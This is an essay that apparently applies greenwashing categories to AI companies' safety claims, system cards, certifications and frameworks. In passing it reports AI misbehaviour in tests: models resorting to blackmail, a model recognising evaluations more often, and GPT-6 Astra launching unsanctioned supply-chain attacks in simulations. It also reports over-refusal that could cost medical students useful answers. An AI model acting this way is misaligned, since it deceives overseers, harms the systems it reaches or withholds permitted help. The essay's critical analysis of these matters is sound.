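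But few people could say what a score of 1.4 means. If it is an average over many conversations, perhaps 40 per cent scored 2 and the rest scored 1, which would suggest frequent but minor lapses. Or perhaps about 4 per cent scored 10 and the rest scored 1, which would suggest rare but extreme ones. These distributions are invented, but they show that a reader needs more than the average to know what kind of behaviour to expect.

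The measure also has limits that matter even to experts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, asked whether an earlier Anthropic model would really have a property if it passed every test for it. He also worried that Claude models were doing most of the evaluation of Claude. Anthropic checked the Mythos audit for favouritism by Claude investigators and found none, since the trends were the same whichever model acted as investigator. But Mythos showed signs of recognising tests about 30 per cent more often than its predecessor did, which makes it harder to know whether it would behave as well outside a test.

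Good results on a familiar test may also fail to carry over to a new one. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the scenarios in which it first found models resorting to blackmail, but when its researchers simulated other situations in which an AI agent could do harm, they again found behaviour that concerned them. So the published test makes "best-aligned" more precise, but also narrower than the phrase suggests. In *Claude Mythos*, his review of the Mythos card, thezvi credits Anthropic with often making this distinction by writing that it observed aligned behaviour rather than that the model was aligned, though he thought the company was less careful elsewhere.

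A published measure therefore makes a claim clear only to readers who can interpret the measure. TerraChoice's criterion refers to the intended consumer, but a system card has several audiences. An alignment researcher can look up the audit and learn what Anthropic meant by "best-aligned". A journalist or a customer might take it to mean "least dangerous", but Anthropic wrote in the same card that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The two statements are compatible, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* points out that the evidence for both lay beyond page 200 of a 303-page document.

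Plain language would help readers more than another number. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", a term that means little by itself, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover security holes nobody knew about and work out how to use them against many well-defended targets, without a human directing it at every stage. Readers can understand that explanation without having seen the underlying tests. Outsiders have also tried to make system cards easier to read. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards that people can use to compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

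### False labels

False labels are easy to confuse with fibbing, and a company commits both sins if it falsely states that a named body has certified its product. But a company's own seal can be a false label even if the company states nothing false.

People can also easily mistake a genuine label for a false one because they read too much into it. One such label is the certificate that AI companies hold under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, documents decisions, monitors performance and responds to problems. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders.

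The certificate has several features that TerraChoice recommended for eco-labels in 2007. An international committee wrote the standard, and outside auditors from private certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, check whether companies meet it. Another standard, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies. A company that passes the audit and displays the certificate is therefore not using a false label.

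But TerraChoice also warned that a strict audit means little if the standard itself is not meaningful, and this one has limited meaning. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing the risks of its models, but the certificate does not show that a particular model is safe. As Bologa writes, it also does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude. The older environmental standard ISO 14001 has the same limit, since it certifies how a company manages its environmental impact, not whether its products are green.

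AWS describes its certificate fairly precisely. Its page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* presents the certificate as outside confirmation that the company actively manages the risks and opportunities of AI. According to *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, an article by the security company Bright Defense, Anthropic described the certification as independent validation of its AI management system, which is accurate. The article reports that OpenAI's security page refers to coverage for its consumer and business "products and models". That may accurately describe which parts of the business the auditors looked at, but a customer could easily conclude that the auditors had approved the models themselves.

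Certifiers encourage such readings too. In *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, the certification company DNV tells potential clients that the certificate demonstrates their commitment to "safe, responsible and ethical" AI. Like TerraChoice with EcoLogo, DNV has an interest in how much the label seems to mean, because it sells the certification. Another certifier, the British Standards Institution, offers a separate technical design assessment that is closer to a check of a product and provides evidence about the product and its development (BSI, 2025). To show customers something about a model, a developer would need that kind of assessment as well as the certificate.

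Testing by a government institute can give a similar impression, even though it involves no certificate. The UK AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests models from the leading developers and has repeatedly declined to act as a certifier. After it had evaluated 16 models, its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. In a separate article on third-party testing, the institute explained that the science was still too young for evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

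Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* also reported in 2024 that the results are a snapshot of a model's capabilities and do not formally designate it safe or unsafe. Testing methods also differ between countries. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected to its lack of common standards with its American counterpart. The same model might therefore look better in one country's tests than in another's.

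A test by the institute can also find problems with a model. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A statement by OpenAI that the institute had tested Astra would be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of approval.

In its reply to the British lawmakers, Google wrote that its models undergo safety checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It did not claim an endorsement, so the sentence is not a plain case of a false label. But "safety check" suggests something that a model passes, and the institute does not pass or fail models. Google DeepMind (2025) created a similar impression in a December post, where it named the outside testers Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode and called Gemini 3 its "most intelligent and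 secure model to date" in the same sentence. The testers had worked on the model, but that description of it was Google's own.

A label is false if the outside body does not exist or did not do the work described. It is also false if the developer attributes to that body a conclusion it never reached. For example, a statement that the UK institute had found a model safe would be a false label, because the institute does not make such findings. If the developer reports the work accurately but readers draw too broad a conclusion, the label is genuine, though the developer may still be at fault for wording that invites that conclusion. None of the statements above by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or AWS is clearly a false label.

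Developers' own rating scales are harder to classify. Anthropic assigns its models "AI Safety Levels", a name that resembles the biosafety levels used in laboratories. A reader who saw "AI Safety Level 3" without context might suppose that a public authority had set the standard, much as a shopper might misread the in-house mark on the aluminium foil in TerraChoice's example. But Anthropic defines the levels in a policy published under its own name, and a higher level means greater danger and stricter safeguards. A level would be a false label only if someone presented it as outside approval.

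### Fibbing

Fibbing was among the rarest sins in TerraChoice's first survey, partly because sellers have little reason to lie when a vague or selective claim makes the same impression with less legal risk. The way TerraChoice looked for false claims also kept the number low.

TerraChoice warned shoppers that fibbing can be difficult to detect, and most of the cases it found involved certifications, which anyone can check against a public list. One maker of caulk claimed an Energy Star registration that the programme's official website appeared to contradict. TerraChoice compared claims with marketing guidance, a method that would seldom expose a false figure for recycled content. Its count of fibs is therefore a minimum, and some claims it recorded under "no proof" may also have been false.

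The facts behind an AI safety claim are usually even less visible. Outsiders rarely know how many times a developer ran a test, which version of the model it tested, or which results it left out. Someone who suspects a false statement usually has to argue from inconsistencies between public documents, which the company can often explain in more than one way.

The best-documented allegation of something close to fibbing concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher reports the Midas Project's argument that, under the Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page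 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed OpenAI's full testing process and had not demonstrated such autonomy. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

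If the critics are right about the framework, OpenAI did not activate all the safeguards associated with the rating, and the sentence in the introduction was at best misleading. If OpenAI is right, the sentence was true. Both sides rely on the same published text, so they disagree about what a rule means. The claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is more a matter of fact, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure this ability, so the claim is a better example of weak proof than of fibbing.

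Gallagher describes another factual dispute, this time over which model Google's Deep Think ran on. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, that scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests by Google had found no safety reason to hold the model back. The following week, Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

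If so, the spokesperson's first statement was false. The timing and the large jump in the score make the suspicion reasonable, but they are indirect evidence. A model can also score higher with more computing time per question, and Deep Think is designed for longer reasoning. Google's internal records would show which model was running, but outsiders cannot see them. Even if the statement was false, the spokesperson might have passed on wrong information in good faith.

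Neither allegation establishes a fib. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model is released. She also writes that Elon Musk's company xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonest answers, but that is a broken promise rather than a false statement.

Falsehoods that developers admit are easier to establish, and they tend to be small. On 8 April 2026, a day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to the new model and that came from Claude Opus 4.6. TerraChoice's only criterion for fibbing is that a claim is false, so the original attribution would meet it, even though Anthropic corrected the error openly and nothing suggests that it meant to deceive anyone.

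## True claims that mislead: hidden trade-offs, irrelevance and the lesser of two evils

A claim can have good evidence behind it and still mislead. A roll of paper towels may contain exactly as much recycled fibre as its label states, yet the buyer may still think too well of it. The three remaining sins on TerraChoice's list, the hidden trade-off, irrelevance and the lesser of two evils, cover claims that may be true but mislead by drawing attention away from other facts. To recognise these sins, a classifier has to know things the claim doesn't state, such as how the paper mill operates or what competing products contain.

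### Hidden trade-offs

A claim with a hidden trade-off presents a product as green on too narrow a basis, and citing a second attribute may not fix this. TerraChoice would fault paper sold as both recycled and bleached without chlorine if the seller ignored energy, water and forests. It compared this to choosing food by its calories without looking at the fat, sugar or vitamins. TerraChoice accepted that marketers could promote one benefit if they knew how the product performed in other respects and shared that information with their customers.

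A refusal rate is a similar kind of claim about an AI model. When Meta released its model Muse Spark in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a refusal rate of 98 per cent on one benchmark related to biological weapons. Biological weapons are a serious danger, and the figure may well be accurate. But it doesn't show whether the model would help someone break into a computer network or follow its operators' instructions when working by itself. A company that called a model safe because of this figure alone would make the same mistake as the paper maker.

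Even for biological weapons, the refusal rate for single requests does not show how the model responds to a persistent user. If each harmful request had an independent 2 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 50 requests would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting at least one answer. Real requests are not independent, because a model that refuses one question will probably refuse a similar one.

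A refusal rate can also hide a trade-off in the ordinary sense, where one thing improves at the expense of another. A developer could raise the rate by training its model to refuse most questions about viruses, which would make the model less useful to medical students. To notice this, a reader would also need to see the refusal rate for harmless questions. TerraChoice used the term more loosely. It counted a claim about recycled fibre as a hidden trade-off if the claim ignored the mill's emissions, even though using recycled fibre does not necessarily make those emissions worse.

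The refusal rate is one of many results in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The report covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It also discusses content safety and the model's general behaviour, which fall outside Meta's framework for catastrophic risks. An advertisement that quoted only the refusal rate would be an example of a hidden trade-off, but Meta is not responsible for which result a journalist chooses to quote.

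Content filtering raises the same difficulty. A filter checks what users type and what the model writes, and can block hate speech or instructions for making a weapon. But a model acting as an agent can delete files or attack another computer without writing anything offensive. A developer's report that its filter blocks nearly all prohibited content is therefore weak evidence about what the model does when it has access to tools.

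### Which harms come first

TerraChoice's definition refers to issues that are "perhaps more important" than the one the seller advertises, so anyone who applies it has to judge which issues matter most. People disagree sharply about this for AI.

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms already happening. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) cites the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* for the view that OpenAI's executives emphasize catastrophic scenarios while deflecting attention from nearer concerns such as job losses. People who worry mainly about catastrophe suspect instead that companies present their work on bias and offensive language as "safety" because it is easier to make progress there than on keeping control of very capable systems.

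Either side could accuse a company of a hidden trade-off over a document that satisfies the other. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight. A model that wrongly rejected a hundred thousand loan applications would not meet this definition. A developer could therefore assess every catastrophic risk the law covers and still omit the harms that Hao's readers care about most.

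Neither omission is necessarily meant to deceive. A researcher who finds the catastrophic scenarios far-fetched may sincerely believe that work on bias is the most useful safety work. Making today's models less harmful may also teach developers something about controlling later ones. A critic who calls this a hidden trade-off may only be ranking the harms differently.

Wilfley and colleagues also tried to measure which words OpenAI itself uses. They collected 454 documents that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote between December 2015 and July 2025, of which 424 were website articles and 30 were research publications that mentioned ethics. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counted how often each appeared each year, and used software to find clusters of related phrases. They also read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the term. The table gives some of their counts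 for the website articles.

| Word or word group | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8 per cent) contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical", and most of those used it once. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. Research papers mentioned ethics more often, in 31 of the 180 publications that the researchers checked (17.2 per cent). Two of the three papers that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

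The contrast between "safety" and "ethics" is too large to be an accident of counting, but the counts are less informative about the dispute over harms. They are raw totals, which rise when a company publishes more. Words can also change meaning, and most of the 143 uses of "policy" in 2017 were as a technical term for the rule by which a program chooses its actions. More importantly, "safety" can refer to child protection as easily as to biological weapons, and an article can discuss discrimination without using the word "ethics". The counts show that OpenAI preferred one vocabulary to another, but not that it discussed catastrophes in place of present harms.

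Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant "ethics-washing", meaning that a company uses ethical language to help its reputation while that language does little to constrain its decisions. Showing this would require comparing OpenAI's words with its conduct, which they recommend for future research.

Environmental claims also require a ranking of harms, but life-cycle assessment makes this easier by adding up what a product uses and emits from raw material to disposal. For a tonne of paper, an analyst would count the wood, water, energy and chemicals that went into it, and the emissions from the mill, the lorries and the landfill. The analyst can then combine methane and other greenhouse gases into a single total, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. With these totals, the analyst can fairly compare the climate effects of two kinds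 of paper.

Environmental impact is only a partial measure for comparing products, because litres of water can't be converted into tonnes of carbon. If one brand of paper uses less water and another causes lower emissions, someone has to decide which matters more. Certification schemes such as EcoLogo and Green Seal make these decisions in advance and publish their criteria. According to TerraChoice, they generally set standards that only the top 20 per cent of products in a category can meet.

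AI developers often lack a reliable measure even for a single hazard. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive. For harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "exploratory". Without a good measure of either risk, nobody can calculate whether a model that is better on one and worse on the other is safer overall.

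Someone classifying claims can still use the hidden trade-off category by naming the hazard that a claim omits. A second person can then check a label such as "Hidden trade-off: does not mention cyberattacks" against the document. The two may still disagree about whether cyberattacks matter enough to make the omission a fault, but the point of disagreement will be clear.

### Irrelevance

TerraChoice advised shoppers to spot irrelevant claims by asking whether every other product in the category could make the same claim. "CFC-free" is irrelevant by this test because no competitor can legally use CFCs. TerraChoice also told marketers not to claim any benefit that most of their competitors shared, so a claim can be irrelevant even if no law requires the benefit.

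Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. By then, having a framework was a weak reason to choose one of these companies over another.

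*California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, then made frameworks compulsory for some AI developers. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model, or begun to train one, with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it every year. It must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

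For a company of this size, "we publish a safety framework" is now an irrelevant claim, much like "CFC-free". A small start-up making the same claim would still be describing a choice. The claim could also help a customer who was considering a developer without a framework. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, for instance, were not on METR's list.

The comparison with CFCs is limited because safety frameworks differ in quality, while all CFC-free shaving gels are equally free of CFCs. In its July 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or did not make clear who had the authority to decide. A claim about what a framework contains can therefore be relevant even when a claim to have one is not. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a "significantly updated and more rigorous"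 framework. Readers could test that claim by comparing the new framework with the old one.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, contains a statement closer to the sin of irrelevance. In a summary dated 23 July 2026, almost seven months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic presented a list of items as showing how it was "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". The list included its system cards and its Frontier Compliance Framework. But SB 53 requires a framework and much of the risk information in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic had written when it first published the compliance framework in December 2025 that transparency practices of this type would become mandatory.

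A reader who saw only the introduction could give Anthropic credit for choosing to do things that it has to do. But further down, Anthropic explains that the Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The entry on system cards has no such explanation. The word "voluntary" is also fair for several commitments on the list, such as those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, because Anthropic made them before the law existed. The introduction is therefore a mild case of irrelevance, which the rest of the page partly corrects.

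Anthropic can also fairly say that it published the first framework, and several companies can say that they published one before any law required it. California's legislature recorded in the law that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. But claims to have published early are about a company's record and would not help a customer judge its current models.

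Some of Anthropic's other practices go beyond the legal minimum. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it explains how its models' abilities, the possible threats and its safeguards fit together, and estimates the overall risk. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but a company could comply by stating that none did. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances, although the company wrote in February 2026 that its models did not yet require one. In April, it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, the power to request such a review. Claims about these practices are relevant as long as most competitors do not do the same.

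Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also calls itself voluntary, which is accurate because a different document fulfils the legal duty. OpenAI makes the same division more plainly, describing its Frontier Governance Framework as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that practices going beyond those requirements belong in its older Preparedness Framework. A company that says it is obeying the law is not claiming special merit, so the sin of irrelevance does not apply.

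### The lesser of two evils

TerraChoice used the term "lesser of two evils" for green claims about products whose whole category was of questionable environmental value. An organic cigarette, for example, may be better for the soil than an ordinary one, but the word "organic" distracts its buyer from the option of not smoking.

The claim "our safest model yet" can distract people in a similar way, because it compares the model with earlier ones and leaves aside whether anyone should be building such models. It distracts them less if the developer also describes the remaining danger, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

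The value of frontier AI is also more disputed than that of cigarettes. Anthropic expects it to speed up scientific discovery and improve health care and education, while warning of serious risks. Someone who thinks the benefits clearly outweigh the risks would not regard the category as an evil at all. The charge is more serious against a company that considers the technology very dangerous and builds it anyway. Anthropic is in that position, and it defends itself by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. The argument depends on four premises:

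1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer in ways that an outsider cannot.
3. A developer that focuses on safety will remain more careful than the companies that would take its place.
4. Its participation will not speed up the race so much that the added danger outweighs these benefits.

METR's list supports the claim that other companies will carry on. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, eleven companies with safety policies would remain, along with others that have none. But each of those companies could make the same argument about the rest. Powerful AI may be inevitable from the point of view of any one developer, even though the developers together are bringing it about.

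Governments could also change what is inevitable. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. This suggests OpenAI, at least, thinks the law can affect how powerful AI arrives. Anthropic could reply that such rules would make development safer without stopping it, and that they have been slow to come. In February, Anthropic wrote that discussion of safety had yet to gain much traction in the federal government, and CSIS found that the most restrictive state proposals had failed. The premise is therefore fairly strong for a single company over the next few years, but much weaker as a claim about what all companies and governments could do together.

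Anthropic's best evidence for its influence is the spread of safety frameworks. The company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies introduced filters like the ones it uses against biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by AI governance researchers at GovAI, adds that these frameworks became a foundation for regulation.

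An objector could answer that the idea did not need a frontier developer, since OpenAI credits METR, which does not build frontier models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. Anthropic could reply that an outside proposal has more effect once a leading company shows that it can follow the proposal and still compete. Both points are plausible, and nobody can observe what would have happened to METR's proposal if Anthropic had not existed.

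In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate the measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry. GovAI's researchers worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they still think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it will not fulfil.

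The same rewrite is relevant to whether a safety-focused developer stays careful. Gallagher describes it as the abandonment of binding commitments, and argues that any company that pauses loses ground to competitors that do not. She sees weaker commitments as the predictable result of companies writing their own rules and judging their own compliance under commercial pressure, not of negligence. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute similarly found that the largest AI companies had weakened important commitments while their models grew more powerful.

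Anthropic gave different reasons for the rewrite. It found its thresholds for dangerous capabilities more ambiguous than it had expected, and it thought that some of the safeguards it had planned for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve. One example it gave was protecting a model against theft by the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". But even if this explanation is honest, Anthropic's presence at the frontier is less reassuring if it cannot provide the safeguards it once thought necessary.

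However, the premise requires only that Anthropic be more careful than the companies that would replace it, and the institute's grades give some support for this. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. By this measure, the difference would be small if Anthropic's customers and researchers moved to Google but large if they moved to xAI. The argument therefore depends on where they would go, which the grades don't show.

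The danger of speeding up the race is the hardest part to assess. The pressure that Gallagher describes acts on every company, so a strong model from Anthropic gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, just as their models do for Anthropic. Anthropic hoped for what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards. Companies can compete in both ways at once, and better safeguards may not make up for having less time to develop them.

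Anthropic can reply that being at the frontier also lets it help defenders. It gave a group of partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work, then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Both groups could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. But Anthropic had also built the kind of tool that made this defence more urgent. Building it did more good than harm only if a less careful company would otherwise have built something comparable soon afterwards, so the reply depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway.

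### Whether abstaining is a real option

TerraChoice accepted some greener versions of harmful products. It acknowledged that commercial insecticides are essential to some kinds of farming, and that a farmer who needs one should choose the greenest. A homeowner who wants a perfect lawn may not need one. Organic tobacco may be the more responsible choice for someone who is going to smoke, although most people would do better not to. Whether a claim counts as a "lesser of two evils" therefore depends partly on whether its audience can realistically do without the product.

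For AI, the answer depends on the audience. A software company whose competitors all use AI may be in the farmer's position. If it is going to buy a model anyway, an accurate comparison helps it find the safest one and does not distract it from a better choice. A school deciding whether its pupils need a chatbot is more like the homeowner, because "the safest chatbot" could draw its attention away from the option of having none.

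Developers can abstain too. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it. Anthropic therefore argues that abstaining would do little good while others continued, not that it has no choice. The farmer's case is different, because the farmer needs the insecticide to protect a crop. Anthropic's argument is closer to one a tobacco company could make, that smokers would buy a worse brand if it stopped selling organic cigarettes. That might be true, but few people would accept it as a reason to leave smoking out of the discussion.

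Anthropic's argument starts from the assumption that powerful AI is dangerous, which makes it more candid than the typical organic cigarette label. It could still mislead lawmakers considering whether to slow the arrival of powerful AI if it led them to treat that arrival as settled. One company cannot make that decision for the others, but governments acting together might be able to. A company's claim to be the most careful developer can therefore be useful to a customer choosing a model and still be an example of the sin of the lesser of two evils when the company repeats it to those governments.

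## Misleading about the firm and misleading about the product

TerraChoice designed its seven sins for claims about products, but a claim to be the most careful AI developer is about a company. Delmas and Burbano distinguish firm-level greenwashing, which misleads people about a company's environmental practices, from product-level greenwashing, which misleads them about the environmental benefits of a product or service.

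Their example of product-level greenwashing is a set of LG Electronics refrigerators that carried the Energy Star label, a US government-backed mark of energy efficiency. Ten of the certified models had the wrong energy use printed on their labels and did not meet the standard. Anyone who measured the refrigerators' electricity use could have discovered this without knowing anything else about LG.

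As an example of firm-level greenwashing, they cite General Electric's "Ecomagination" campaign, which advertised the company's environmental work while the company lobbied against new clean-air requirements from the Environmental Protection Agency. Everything in the advertisements could have been true, so a reader had to compare them with GE's lobbying to see the fault.

AI developers make claims about their products, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests, and about themselves, such as that the company puts safety first. The experts who graded AI companies for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticized both. They objected that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The index also found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their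 companies' commercial and political conduct.

### Four groups of firms

Delmas and Burbano sort firms by two questions: whether their environmental performance is good or poor, and whether they communicate positively about it.

| | Poor performance | Good performance |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates positively | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| Does not communicate | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

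A firm can become a greenwashing firm in two ways. A silent brown firm can start to advertise, or a vocal green firm can keep advertising while its performance slips. In the second case, the firm's statements may not change at all, so anyone who classifies firms this way has to recheck their conduct from time to time.

The scheme assumes that no firm would criticise its own poor performance, so communication ranges only from silence to praise. But AI developers publish bad test results in their system cards, and the scheme has no row for a company that does this. Warnings about the technology are a different case. According to the index, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI at roughly 25 per cent. This is not an admission that Anthropic's own safety work is poor, and it may make the company look more responsible.

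### The missing threshold

To use the table, a classifier needs a measure of performance and a threshold for good performance. The institute's grades can serve as the measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promote their safety work, so their classification depends only on their performance. On the index's scale, a C is worth 2.0 points, a C+ 2.3 and a B 3.0. The table uses the July 2026 scores and, for comparison, those from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

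| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | 2026 group if C is good | If C+ is good | If B is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Vocal green | Vocal green | Greenwashing |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Vocal green | Greenwashing | Greenwashing |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Vocal green | Greenwashing | Greenwashing |

All three companies are vocal green firms if a C counts as good performance, but greenwashing firms if good performance requires a B. Delmas and Burbano wanted to explain why poor performers advertise, so they didn't need a rule for choosing the threshold and don't give one. Anyone who uses their table to accuse a particular company needs such a rule and should choose it before looking at the scores.

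Any threshold also lets a small difference in score change a firm's classification. Google DeepMind passes the C threshold by 0.01 points. It would have been classified as a greenwashing firm in 2025 and a vocal green firm in 2026. Its safety work may have improved, but the index also changed: the latest edition has two new indicators and a new reviewer.

The index also gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 two different letter grades, a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Rounding to the nearest grade would make it a C+, but would also raise Anthropic's 2.66 to a B-, which the index does not give it.

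### How the institute makes the grades

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

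The reviewers had a written description of each letter grade, and these descriptions justify a threshold better than the letters alone. For information sharing, a B means that a company shares clear information on key matters and publicly supports most safety initiatives. A C means that it offers "limited or curated" information and takes mixed or neutral positions on regulation. Someone who sets the threshold at B can therefore explain what they are asking of a company, and others can argue about whether it is reasonable.

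A classifier should use a firm's grade in the domain that a claim is about, because the overall average can hide how the firm performs there. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which concerns its plans for keeping very capable AI under control. With the threshold at C, Anthropic would be a vocal green firm when it praises its openness and a greenwashing firm when it praises those plans.

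The index also counts some communication as performance. Its information-sharing domain covers what companies disclose, what their leaders say about extreme risks and which laws they support. Google DeepMind averages about 2.01 across the six domains, including a B- (about 2.7) for information sharing. Without that domain, its average would be about 1.87, below a C. A company could therefore become a vocal green firm partly by communicating more, although the table is supposed to separate performance from communication.

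The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. A company that exaggerated its safety work in those reports could get a higher grade and look less like a greenwashing firm. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. The grades could still be fair, but a panel with other views might have graded the companies differently.

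### Five ways for a firm to mislead

The four groups show which firms to suspect, but not how a firm misleads people. *Fuzzy Reporting as a Way for a Company to Greenwash* (Contreras-Pacheco and Claasen, 2017) lists five ways to do so. The first four in the table come from a 1992 Greenpeace book, and the business scholar Pascual Berrone added the fifth, fuzzy reporting, in 2016.

| Form | What the company does |
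|---|---|
| Dirty business | Promotes sustainable practices or products that are not representative of its inherently unsustainable business |
| Ad bluster | Uses advertising to divert attention, by exaggerating achievements or presenting programmes unrelated to the main concern |
| Political spin | Influences regulators or governments to obtain benefits that affect sustainability |
| "It's the law, stupid!" | Proclaims achievements or commitments that the law already requires |
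| Fuzzy reporting | Uses sustainability reports, a one-way channel, to twist the truth or project a positive image |

Dirty business resembles the lesser of two evils, but it adds a useful test of whether the advertised practice is representative of the company's business. An oil company that fills its advertisements with wind turbines fails this test if nearly all its revenue comes from oil. For an AI developer, one could compare the prominence of safety research in its publicity with the share of its staff, money or computing power that the research receives.

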